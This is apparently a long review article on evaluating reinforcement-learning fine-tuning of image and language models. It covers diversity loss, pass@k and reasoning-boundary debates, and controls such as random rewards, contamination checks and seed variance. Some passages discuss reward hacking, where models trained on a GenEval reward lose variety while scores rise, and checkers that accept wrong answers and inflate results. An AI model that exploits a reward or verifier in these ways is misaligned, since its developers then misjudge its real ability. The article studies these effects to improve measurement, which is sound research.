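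They also scored the images with ImageReward, which they had not used in training. Within 30 training steps on GenEval, the average ImageReward score on GenEval prompts rose from 0.84 to 1.12, while DreamSim diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. On DrawBench, a separate set of prompts, the ImageReward score rose from 0.86 to 1.03 and diversity fell from 0.274 to 0.186. With further training, the ImageReward score on GenEval prompts reached about 1.2, and diversity was about half its initial level.

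For this reason, the study reports preference scores but does not use them to measure reward hacking. ImageReward was not used in training, but it scores each image separately, so it could not detect that the images for a prompt had become alike. Using several such scores doesn't solve the problem. One publicly released model, trained on PickScore and related preference scores as well as GenEval, had an ImageReward of 1.48 and a diversity of only 0.102.

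The preference scores were still useful for detecting damage to individual images. When the team trained for legible text with a weak KL penalty, ImageReward fell from 1.00 to 0.55, and PickScore fell too.

Their own method adds a second reward derived from a measure of the whole distribution. In the MMD version, this second reward increases with an image's distance from the model's other images for that prompt and decreases with its distance from the initial model's images. The other versions use Fréchet distance and DreamSim diversity. The table compares these versions with the best setting of the same training algorithm, RAM, using only an approximate KL penalty. Each model is the first checkpoint to reach a training reward of 0.96, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

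| Model | GenEval: drift (FID) | GenEval: diversity | Text: drift (FID) | Text: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| KL penalty only | 120 | 0.174 | 137 | 0.192 |
| With MMD reward | 111 | 0.196 | 125 | 0.197 |
| With Fréchet reward | 112 | 0.193 | 121 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim reward | 114 | 0.225 | 136 | 0.224 |

Comparing models at equal reward makes drift easier to interpret. Some drift is necessary to raise the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.96, but if two models reach the same score, the one that drifted further probably changed more than the task required. The added rewards preserved part of the initial model's variety. On GenEval, the DreamSim reward kept 75% of it, compared with 58% for the KL penalty alone. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to the initial model also preserves its biases.

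### Loss of diversity in text

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the same kind of loss in Olmo 3, a family of open language models with a released checkpoint from every training stage. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and computed the average distance between the outputs' text embeddings. This distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final reasoning model and 0.11 in the final instruction model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

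Most of this loss came before reinforcement learning. The reasoning model lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised training and another 4% in direct preference optimisation (DPO), then regained 4% in reinforcement learning. The instruction model lost 38%, 23% and 5% at the same three stages. Anyone comparing only the base and final models would have attributed losses to reinforcement learning that it mostly did not cause. These figures are averages, and the effect of reinforcement learning was much larger on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the instruction model. Both models trained on rewards that a program could check, so these results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning with a reward model.

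Counting distinct words can give the wrong answer about diversity. On creative-writing prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for the reasoning model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model was telling similar stories in more varied words. An AI judge still preferred the final models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. The final model would probably be better for someone reading one story, but it might not be for someone who wanted ten different ideas.

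### When less diversity is wanted

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct outputs only. On IFEval, which tests whether replies follow stated constraints, 83% of the fall in diversity remained. The share was 57–64% on mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so wrong programs accounted for nearly all of the loss there. Variety among correct answers affects how much a model gains from repeated attempts.

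*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines quality and diversity in one measure. For code, this is the number of distinct working programs divided by the total number of samples. Two programs count as the same if they give identical outputs on every test input. For example, if a base model writes 16 programs and 4 distinct ones work, it scores 0.25. If a fine-tuned model writes 16 programs and 14 work, but only 7 of those are distinct, it scores 0.44, although its working programs repeat one another more.

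This pattern also appeared in real models. On 108 open-ended programming tasks, preference-trained models had more diversity by this standard than base or supervised models, but less among their working programs alone. Which figure matters depends on the use, since someone who can easily discard broken programs may prefer the base model. The paper's alternative pairwise formula is less convincing because it counts a working and a broken program as fully different. A model that wrote the same working program half the time and broken code the rest would score about 0.5.

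Which differences matter also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts into eight types. Replies to a factual question with one answer don't need to vary, while replies to a mathematics problem may usefully differ in method but should agree on the answer. Replies to a request for a story should differ in plot or setting. Twenty-two people judged whether pairs of replies were meaningfully different. AI judges that were told what kind of difference to look for matched these judgements closely, with correlations of 0.90 or higher, compared with about 0.8 for embedding distance and 0.65 for vocabulary measures. The study used only 105 pairs and left out mathematics, so it gives little support for using such judges to compare solution methods.

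A narrow default can also be reasonable if users can still ask for something else. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by training models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models increasingly chose that side on neutral prompts, as intended, but they also became worse at taking the other side when instructed to, and mostly could no longer identify which answer expressed it. The training was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary models may lose less. An evaluator who samples only neutral prompts cannot tell whether a model has just narrowed its default or has also lost the ability to give other answers on request.

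### Diversity as a training reward

Once developers train a model on a diversity measure, a higher score on that measure is no longer independent evidence of diversity. For example, *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the training signal for images that are both high in quality and unlike the others for the same prompt. A model trained this way could learn to vary features that raise the diversity score, even if people barely notice the difference.

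Passaro and colleagues guard against this by excluding any measure whose feature network is the same as, or closely related to, one used in training. Their DreamSim reward uses DINO, one of DreamSim's networks, so they evaluate with another, OpenCLIP. On the text-writing task, the model trained with the DreamSim reward was more diverse than the initial model according to DINO (0.355 against 0.307) but less diverse according to OpenCLIP (0.224 against 0.258). Training on the DINO measure probably explains only part of this gap, because diversity also fell less under DINO than under OpenCLIP in the model trained with the KL penalty alone.

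The largest gain in the study, 29% more diversity on GenEval, comes from the model trained on average DreamSim distance. The evaluation also measures average DreamSim distance, so it uses the same formula as training, even though its features come from a different network. The MMD version, which gained 13% on GenEval, is better evidence that the method preserves variety because it trains on distances between the generator's own compressed representations of images and uses no separate feature network.

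## Did the model gain an ability, or only use an old one more reliably?

When a program can mark each output right or wrong, an evaluator can measure how much lost variety hurts performance by giving the model several attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Evaluators average this over all the problems in a test.

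Drawing exactly k answers and looking for a correct one gives a noisy result. Evaluators usually draw a larger number n, count the correct answers c, and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers, chosen from the n drawn, that contain no correct answer. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives 0.67. Unlike the estimator, which is unbiased, this shortcut is too low on average.

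### Why one attempt is not enough

Accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rises when a model learns to solve new problems, but also when it more consistently solves problems it could already solve. For example, suppose a test has two problems. The initial model solves them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, and the fine-tuned model with probabilities 0.95 and 0.001.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Initial model: mean pass@k | Fine-tuned model: mean pass@k |
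|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Training nearly doubled pass@1 but made the model 20 times less likely to solve the second problem on any one attempt. A different fine-tuned model that solved the two problems with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 would have the same pass@1 of 0.48, but its pass@100 would be almost 1. Pass@k therefore distinguishes the two models only at larger values of k.

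### Initial models catch up when given more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models in this way before and after training with a reward for correct answers. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested models trained for programming and for geometry problems with diagrams. They drew 128 answers per problem on most of the mathematics tests and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems, including AIME 2024.

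The fine-tuned models led when given few attempts, but the initial models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the initial 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per question. On AIME 2024, the initial 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the fine-tuned version solved. Among the programming problems listed, the fine-tuned model failed four that the initial model had solved and solved one that the initial model had not.

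Yue and colleagues describe this reversal as consistent across all their benchmarks, but their comparison of six training algorithms had mixed results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each algorithm on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others. The initial model's pass@256 was 69.1%. Three of the trained models scored slightly higher, at up to 69.7%, and the other three scored between 67.0% and 68.3%. On MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, all six scored slightly above the initial model. The decline is much clearer with longer training. The table shows the results on the 821 problems for GRPO, a common algorithm that uses the average reward of a group of answers as its baseline.

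| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, so most of the later gain was overfitting. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their mathematics models, whose average pass@256 fell below the initial model's after about 300 steps.

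Lower randomness explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the fine-tuned model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the initial model's, it improved slightly but still scored below the initial model. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions scored above its initial model at every k. Imitation can supply solutions that the model would rarely or never sample itself.

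### Why rare solutions disappear

The ideal solution to the KL-regularised objective makes correct answers more probable on every problem that the initial model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. With a pass-or-fail reward and β = 0.5, it would raise the success rates in the two-problem example from 0.50 to 0.88 and from 0.02 to 0.13. The losses must therefore come from how training approximates that solution.

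Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the losses to the small number of answers sampled per problem during training. Zhou predicts that the losses will fall on "boundary" problems, which the initial model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Training often samples eight answers per problem. At a success rate of 1%, all eight are wrong 92% of the time. The model then learns nothing from that problem, and training on easier ones can make correct answers to it even rarer.

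Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times and found that pass@256 on boundary problems fell by an average of 39 points. A modified method first drew eight answers to each problem from the initial model. If all eight were wrong, it kept the model close to its initial behaviour on that problem instead of training on the reward. On olympiad-level test problems, the modified method reached a pass@256 of 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for the unmodified method and 69.1% for the initial model. It also raised pass@1 from the unmodified method's 25.1% to 29.0%.

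This would be good evidence that the losses are avoidable, but the study's figures need checking. One table reports an average of 654 lost boundary problems and another reports 201 lost problems of all kinds, which cannot both be right if they count the same thing. The pass@1 and pass@256 figures for the initial model and one ordinary training run also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so the study may not be independent confirmation.

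Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that some loss is unavoidable under certain assumptions. The proof treats a model as a mixture of fixed solution strategies. If the model picks strategy j with probability wⱼ, and that strategy solves problem x with probability qₓⱼ, its success rate on the problem is

$$p_x=\sum_j w_j\,q_{xj}.$$

Training shifts probability towards the strategies that succeed most often on average. Liu assumes that each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can. Because the probabilities sum to 1, favouring one strategy takes probability from another, and the problems that only the other strategy solves become harder. Liu also assumes that the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies with below-average success. Under these assumptions, training that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on the hardest problems, so the initial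 model's pass@k must overtake the trained model's at some large k.

For example, suppose strategy A always solves three of four problems and strategy B always solves the fourth. A model that uses A 60% of the time and B 40% has a pass@1 of 0.55. If training changes the split to 90% and 10%, pass@1 rises to 0.70, but pass@10 falls from nearly 1 to 0.91.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a third strategy solved all four problems, moving towards it would not make any of them harder. Liu also shows that when hard problems have a successful backup strategy, training can make some problem harder without the initial model overtaking the trained one. More importantly, the strategies never change, so training cannot improve one or combine two into a new one. Liu's statement that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" therefore follows partly from this assumption. Liu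 did not train a language model, and the only example from real models uses Zhou's figures.

### Cases where training extended what the model could solve

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Most mathematics benchmarks don't meet the first condition, because pretraining data contain a lot of similar material.

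Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, selected training problems by difficulty. In each of three rounds, they gave the current model 256 attempts at every training problem, then picked 10 that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that were slightly too hard for it to solve. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these, then applied reinforcement learning to a wider set of problems. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the initial models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

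The initial models had failed on 538 problems, counting each model's failures separately. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these, but the totals imply that they failed on 38 problems the initial models had solved. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher's solutions could have supplied the missing methods. Some of the initial scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model already trained to reason at length, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 in 256 attempts. If a length limit or the answer format lowered its score, part of its gain may not be new mathematical ability.

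The strongest case comes from a task outside ordinary mathematics. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They first gave the model supervised training on about 19,500 examples, so it already had some skill at the task before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 on 300 test problems from 18.7% to 65.7%.

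The fine-tuned model had the higher pass@k at every k. At k = 256 it solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the initial model, and its pass@8 of 88.2% was higher than the initial model's pass@256. It solved 33 problems that the initial model did not, and missed one that the initial model solved. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256, but the initial model's gain from each doubling of k had shrunk from 5.8 points to 4.3 and then 2.7. If its gains kept shrinking at that rate, it would never reach 96%, although three steps are a weak basis for a forecast.

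The model's low starting point and the training method may explain the difference from the earlier mathematics results. Before any of this training, Qwen3.8-27B produced an acceptable specification in four attempts for only 14.3% of the problems, so it had much to learn. The reward gave partial credit, for example 0.1 if a specification failed to compile and 0.2 if it compiled but failed its tests. In 37% of the groups of attempts at writing specifications, none fully succeeded, so the model would have learned nothing from those groups with a pass-or-fail reward. Partial credit still separated better attempts from worse ones in 88% of them. The model also practised repairing its failed attempts using error messages, which contained information that its own samples did not.

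### Lucky guesses and unsound reasoning

A model is more likely to guess a correct answer when k is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the initial model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the fine-tuned model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These checks suggest that guessing does not explain the initial models' success, but they cover few problems.

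Judging whether reasoning is sound is also difficult. Yue and colleagues print two solutions as examples of correct reasoning, but one of them reaches the right answer, 73, through two mistakes that cancel out. It uses 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

Programs that pass a full set of tests are much harder to produce by luck, but any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers can inflate pass@k. If a model never solves a problem and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of its answers, its measured pass@256 will be 0.92. Wang and colleagues used tests and AI judges to decide which specifications to accept. When two members of the team reviewed 100 accepted outputs from the fine-tuned models, they confirmed 90. Such errors could raise the scores of both the initial and the fine-tuned model, but only the fine-tuned one had trained on these checks.

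A correct answer may also depend little on the reasoning before it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning short at each point, made the model answer, and measured how much the probability of its final answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning. A difference near zero means the answer was already set before the reasoning began. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with a reward for correct answers, and this measure fell on 19 of them. On 17 tasks, another model also became less able to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. The model may have gained an ability in these cases, but higher accuracy would be poor evidence that its reasoning had improved.

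### Failed attempts do not prove that an ability is absent

If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,024 failures, the limit is about 0.3%. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution with enough attempts, so "cannot solve" is only meaningful for a stated number of attempts. The result also depends on the sampling settings. At each step, Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. A solution that needs an excluded token will never appear, however many answers the evaluator draws.

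Chance also affects lists of problems that only one model solved. Suppose two identical models each solve a problem 0.3% of the time. In 256 attempts each, there is about a 50% chance that exactly one of them will solve it, which would look like an ability gained or lost. Over many problems, though, each model should have about the same number of these chance solves. The counts of 33 against 1 in the specification experiment, and 226 against 38 in the curriculum experiment, are far too uneven for chance alone to explain.

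Developers can also train for pass@k directly. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) compare several methods for doing so. With a pass-or-fail reward, the slope of pass@k with respect to a problem's success rate is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

Training for pass@8 gives a problem with a success rate of 0.02 a weight of 6.9 and one with a success rate of 0.5 a weight of only 0.06, whereas ordinary training for pass@1 weights them equally. A model trained for pass@k may preserve rare solutions better, but an evaluator should also report results for other values of k, since training may have improved pass@k at the chosen value while lowering pass@1.

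### Who needs hundreds of attempts?

Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if the user has no way to tell which answer is correct. A programmer with a good test suite or a mathematician with a proof checker can find the one success among hundreds of failures, and may be willing to pay for the attempts. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one answer, so the fine-tuned model in the two-problem example is clearly better for them. A majority vote over 100 answers probably wouldn't let the initial model solve the second problem, because a common wrong answer could easily outnumber the two or so correct ones.

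When a model can make many attempts, making them independently may not work best. On a set of programming contest problems, Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned model solved 61.3% in 16 independent attempts, but 82.7% when it could use feedback to revise its work over 16 attempts. An evaluator should therefore report results for the number and kind of attempts that users will actually make, and use larger values of k to look for abilities the model gained or lost in training.

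## How can you tell that the objective caused the gain?

A higher score after training, whether the model gets one attempt or hundreds, does not show which part of the training produced it. Reinforcement learning also gives a model practice with a type of prompt and an answer format, and it concentrates probability on outputs the model already favoured. Any of these can raise a score even if the reward carries no useful information. To separate the causes, an evaluator can run an experiment with comparison conditions that each isolate one possible cause, and repeat it enough times to rule out chance.

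### Measuring the initial model at its best

A poor prompt or answer format can make the initial model look much weaker than it is. Training may then seem to improve the model's ability when it has only taught the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, by 19.4% over the default prompt. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised the same model's score from 49.4% to 64.4% by making it begin every reply with "Let's solve this using Python", although it could not run the code.

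Shao and colleagues also trained this model with a reward for correct answers, which raised its score by 29.1 points, from 49.4% to 78.5%. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 64.3% for the model before this training, using settings tuned to suit it. From that baseline, the gain would be about 14 points. This comparison is rough, because better settings might have raised the trained model's score too. Each model should therefore get its own best prompt and settings, chosen on problems outside the test.

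Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning against official or standardised scores. Most had substantially understated the initial model's score, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the initial model's official or standardised score. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, which the trained models were not given, but they still consider the comparison reasonable because adding examples to a prompt takes almost no effort.

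### Equal budgets

If the fine-tuned model gets several attempts per problem and the initial model gets one, the extra attempts alone can produce a gain. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a recurring fault in published comparisons and recommends plotting accuracy against the number of attempts for both models.

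The limit on reply length also has to be the same for both models, and high enough for both to finish. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits cut off solutions and reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long answers. The evaluations they reviewed set limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. A low limit reduces the score of whichever model writes more, so a fine-tuned model can score higher merely because it learned to write shorter replies.

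### Supervised training and choosing the best sample

Ordinary supervised training on the same prompts shows how much of the gain comes from practice with the material. It produced over half of the gain in Chang and colleagues' experiment with BLEU, but less than half in *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026). On seven sets of factual questions in that paper, Qwen2.5-3B gave exactly the right answer 13.4% of the time without training, 17.6% after supervised training and 22.9% after reinforcement learning. Some of the baseline figures come from earlier papers, so this may not be a single controlled experiment.

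A supervised control can also show that reinforcement learning did not cause a change. Tu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning makes models attempt questions they would once have declined. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 1,136, compared with 103 for a reasoning model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning. But the count was 102 for a model with only supervised training in reasoning, so the supervised training could account for the whole change.

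A comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised training is fair only if both use the same information. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that supervised training on reasoning written by larger models generalised better than reinforcement learning, but those examples contained methods that a reward for correct answers does not supply. If a dataset has only final answers, a closer control is to train the initial model on its own solutions, keeping only those the checker accepts.

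Another control uses the reward without training. The evaluator draws n outputs from the initial model for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest training reward. If these outputs are as good as single outputs from the fine-tuned model, the reward was useful, but training mainly removed the need to draw and score extra samples, which may still be worthwhile. With a pass-or-fail reward, this compares the initial model's pass@n with the fine-tuned model's pass@1. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained two models on arithmetic with correct rewards. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B outperformed the best of 16 samples from its initial version, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not.

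### Training with a constant reward

The most direct way to test whether a gain depends on what the reward measures is to replace the reward with a constant or a coin toss and change nothing else. This control goes back to *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019), which trained a German–English translation system with a reward based on BLEU and raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. Repeating the training with a reward of 1 for every output raised the score to 30.72.

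In theory, a constant reward c has no effect on average, because the probabilities of all outputs always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[c\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)] = c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0.$$

Each update still changes the model by making the sampled word more probable. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 80% and another 20%. On average, four updates in five raise the first word's probability slightly, and the fifth raises the second word's by about four times as much. These effects cancel over many samples, but training visits most contexts only a few times, so the more probable word usually becomes even more probable. Choshen and colleagues call this effect "peakiness" and suggest that it improved the translations. When they subtracted a constant from the BLEU-based reward so that it averaged zero, the system stopped improving.

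*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) did not reproduce the gain. With a constant reward, peakiness increased but BLEU rose by only 0.09 on average, so peakiness does not reliably improve translation. That experiment adapted a system to a new kind of text, which may explain the different result.

### Training with random rewards

A constant reward has no effect in GRPO, because every answer's reward then equals the group average, which is the baseline. Shao and colleagues therefore gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, and compared this with several other rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

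| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority answer | Matching the initial model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Matching a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting something in the answer box | 13.8 |

On these figures, the correct reward added only 7.7 points more than the random reward. This difference only roughly measures the effect of the reward's content, because both rewards may have repaired the same poor starting format. The result also depended on the model, since random and incorrect rewards gave Llama and OLMo models little improvement or made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage even for Qwen, and the other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

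Training with random rewards also made the model write code more often. Before training, 65% of its solutions used Python code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with about 28% of solutions in ordinary language. After training, 95.6% used code. If the accuracy of each type had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, or nearly half of the gain. The true effect could be smaller, because the model may have been using code on the easier problems before training.

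Shao and colleagues suspect that random rewards can improve a model because of clipping, a feature of GRPO. When a token's probability moves outside a band around its old value, usually from 0.8 to 1.2 times that value, GRPO discards updates that would push it further and keeps those that bring it back. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the correction can raise or lower the probability. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the correction can only raise it. Random rewards could therefore strengthen behavior the model already has. Without clipping, random rewards produced no reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance.

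### Test questions in the training data

Wu and colleagues proposed contamination as another explanation. A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data include its questions, often with solutions. To test for this, they gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any of the LiveMathBench problems released in 2025. Tu and colleagues found the same pattern in the newer Qwen3-14B-Base. Given 80% of each problem, it answered 58.2% of MATH500 correctly and none of AIME 2025. Success at this test is strong evidence of contamination, but failure does not show that a benchmark is clean, since a model may have seen the questions worded differently.

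Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five calculation steps per problem and once with ten. Rewarding correct answers gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH500 by getting the model to recall memorised answers. The experiment is good evidence that the MATH500 gains do not carry over to new arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memorisation caused them, because the two tests also differ in the kind of problem.

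Random rewards can raise scores on new problems too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems and two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from just after the start of a later stage with more selective data. They sampled replies from each checkpoint, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same replies and rewards. The table gives the results of 16 runs for each combination.

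| Source of replies | Checkpoint trained | Initial accuracy | Mean gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so the quality of the sampled replies cannot fully explain the gain. Memorised test questions cannot fully explain it either, although the selective data may have included similar problems. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. The best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run exceeded 23% without that instruction.

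The average over all runs is the right figure for a random-reward control, because the best runs are a poor guide to what random rewards usually do. The run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 runs in its group gained only about 0.4 points on average. Choosing the best run also requires the correct answers, which is information that a random reward leaves out.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause of these gains as unsettled, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. An evaluator can still use random rewards as a control without knowing the cause. If random rewards produce most of the gain on a benchmark, that benchmark cannot show that the real reward caused the gain.

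### How much scores move by chance

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They report this variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the standard deviation for 30 independent answers cannot exceed 9.1, so the upper figure is more likely a range. Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing either the cut-off for unlikely tokens or the computing cluster moved them by up to 8.

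They then retested published models under standard conditions, with ten seeds for each AIME test. The table shows three models that all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with Tu and colleagues' separate retest for comparison. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

| Model | AIME 2024: published | AIME 2024: Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME 2024: Tu and colleagues | AIME 2025: Hochlehnert and colleagues |
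|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | – | 28.7 ± 4.8 | – | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 30.9 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 31.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 38.5 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

Open-RS3's gain almost disappeared, while DeepScaleR kept a clear lead on both tests. Gains were also larger when the starting model had not already been trained in reasoning. Oat-Zero, for example, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 64.3% to 79.4%.

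STILL-3 seems to have improved on AIME 2024, although Hochlehnert and colleagues report no significant improvement. The standard error of a ten-seed average is the standard deviation divided by √10. By that measure, the gain of 6.0 points is about 2.6 standard errors, which sampling alone would rarely produce. The gain on AIME 2025 is 1.7 points, less than one standard error, so the improvement may be specific to the 2024 problems.

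### Problems, samples and training runs

If a model has an accuracy of p on a test of N problems, with one answer to each, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At 50% accuracy on 30 problems, this is 9.1 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 32% to 68%. Part of the uncertainty comes from which problems are in the test, and part from which answers the model happens to give. With m answers per problem,

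$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{m}\Big],$$

where pᵢ is the model's success rate on problem i. Suppose the test comes from a large pool in which the model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Drawing 64 answers per problem cuts the sampling part of the error from 5.5 points to 0.7, but the part due to the choice of problems stays at 7.3. More samples therefore measure performance on these 30 problems more precisely, but do much less to show how the model would do on others.

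Comparing both models on the same problems removes most of that remaining error, because a hard set of problems lowers both scores. Suppose training raises the success rates from 90% to 95% and from 10% to 25%, for an average gain of 10 points. The table gives the standard error of the measured gain.

| Comparison on 30 problems | One answer per problem | 64 answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each model tested on different problems | 12.8 points | 9.8 points |
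| Both models tested on the same problems | 8.4 points | 1.4 points |

Testing both models on the same problems reduces the standard error only if the evaluator calculates the gain on each problem and then the standard error of those gains. Treating the two averages as independent would still give an error of 9.8 points, which would make a clear gain look like chance.

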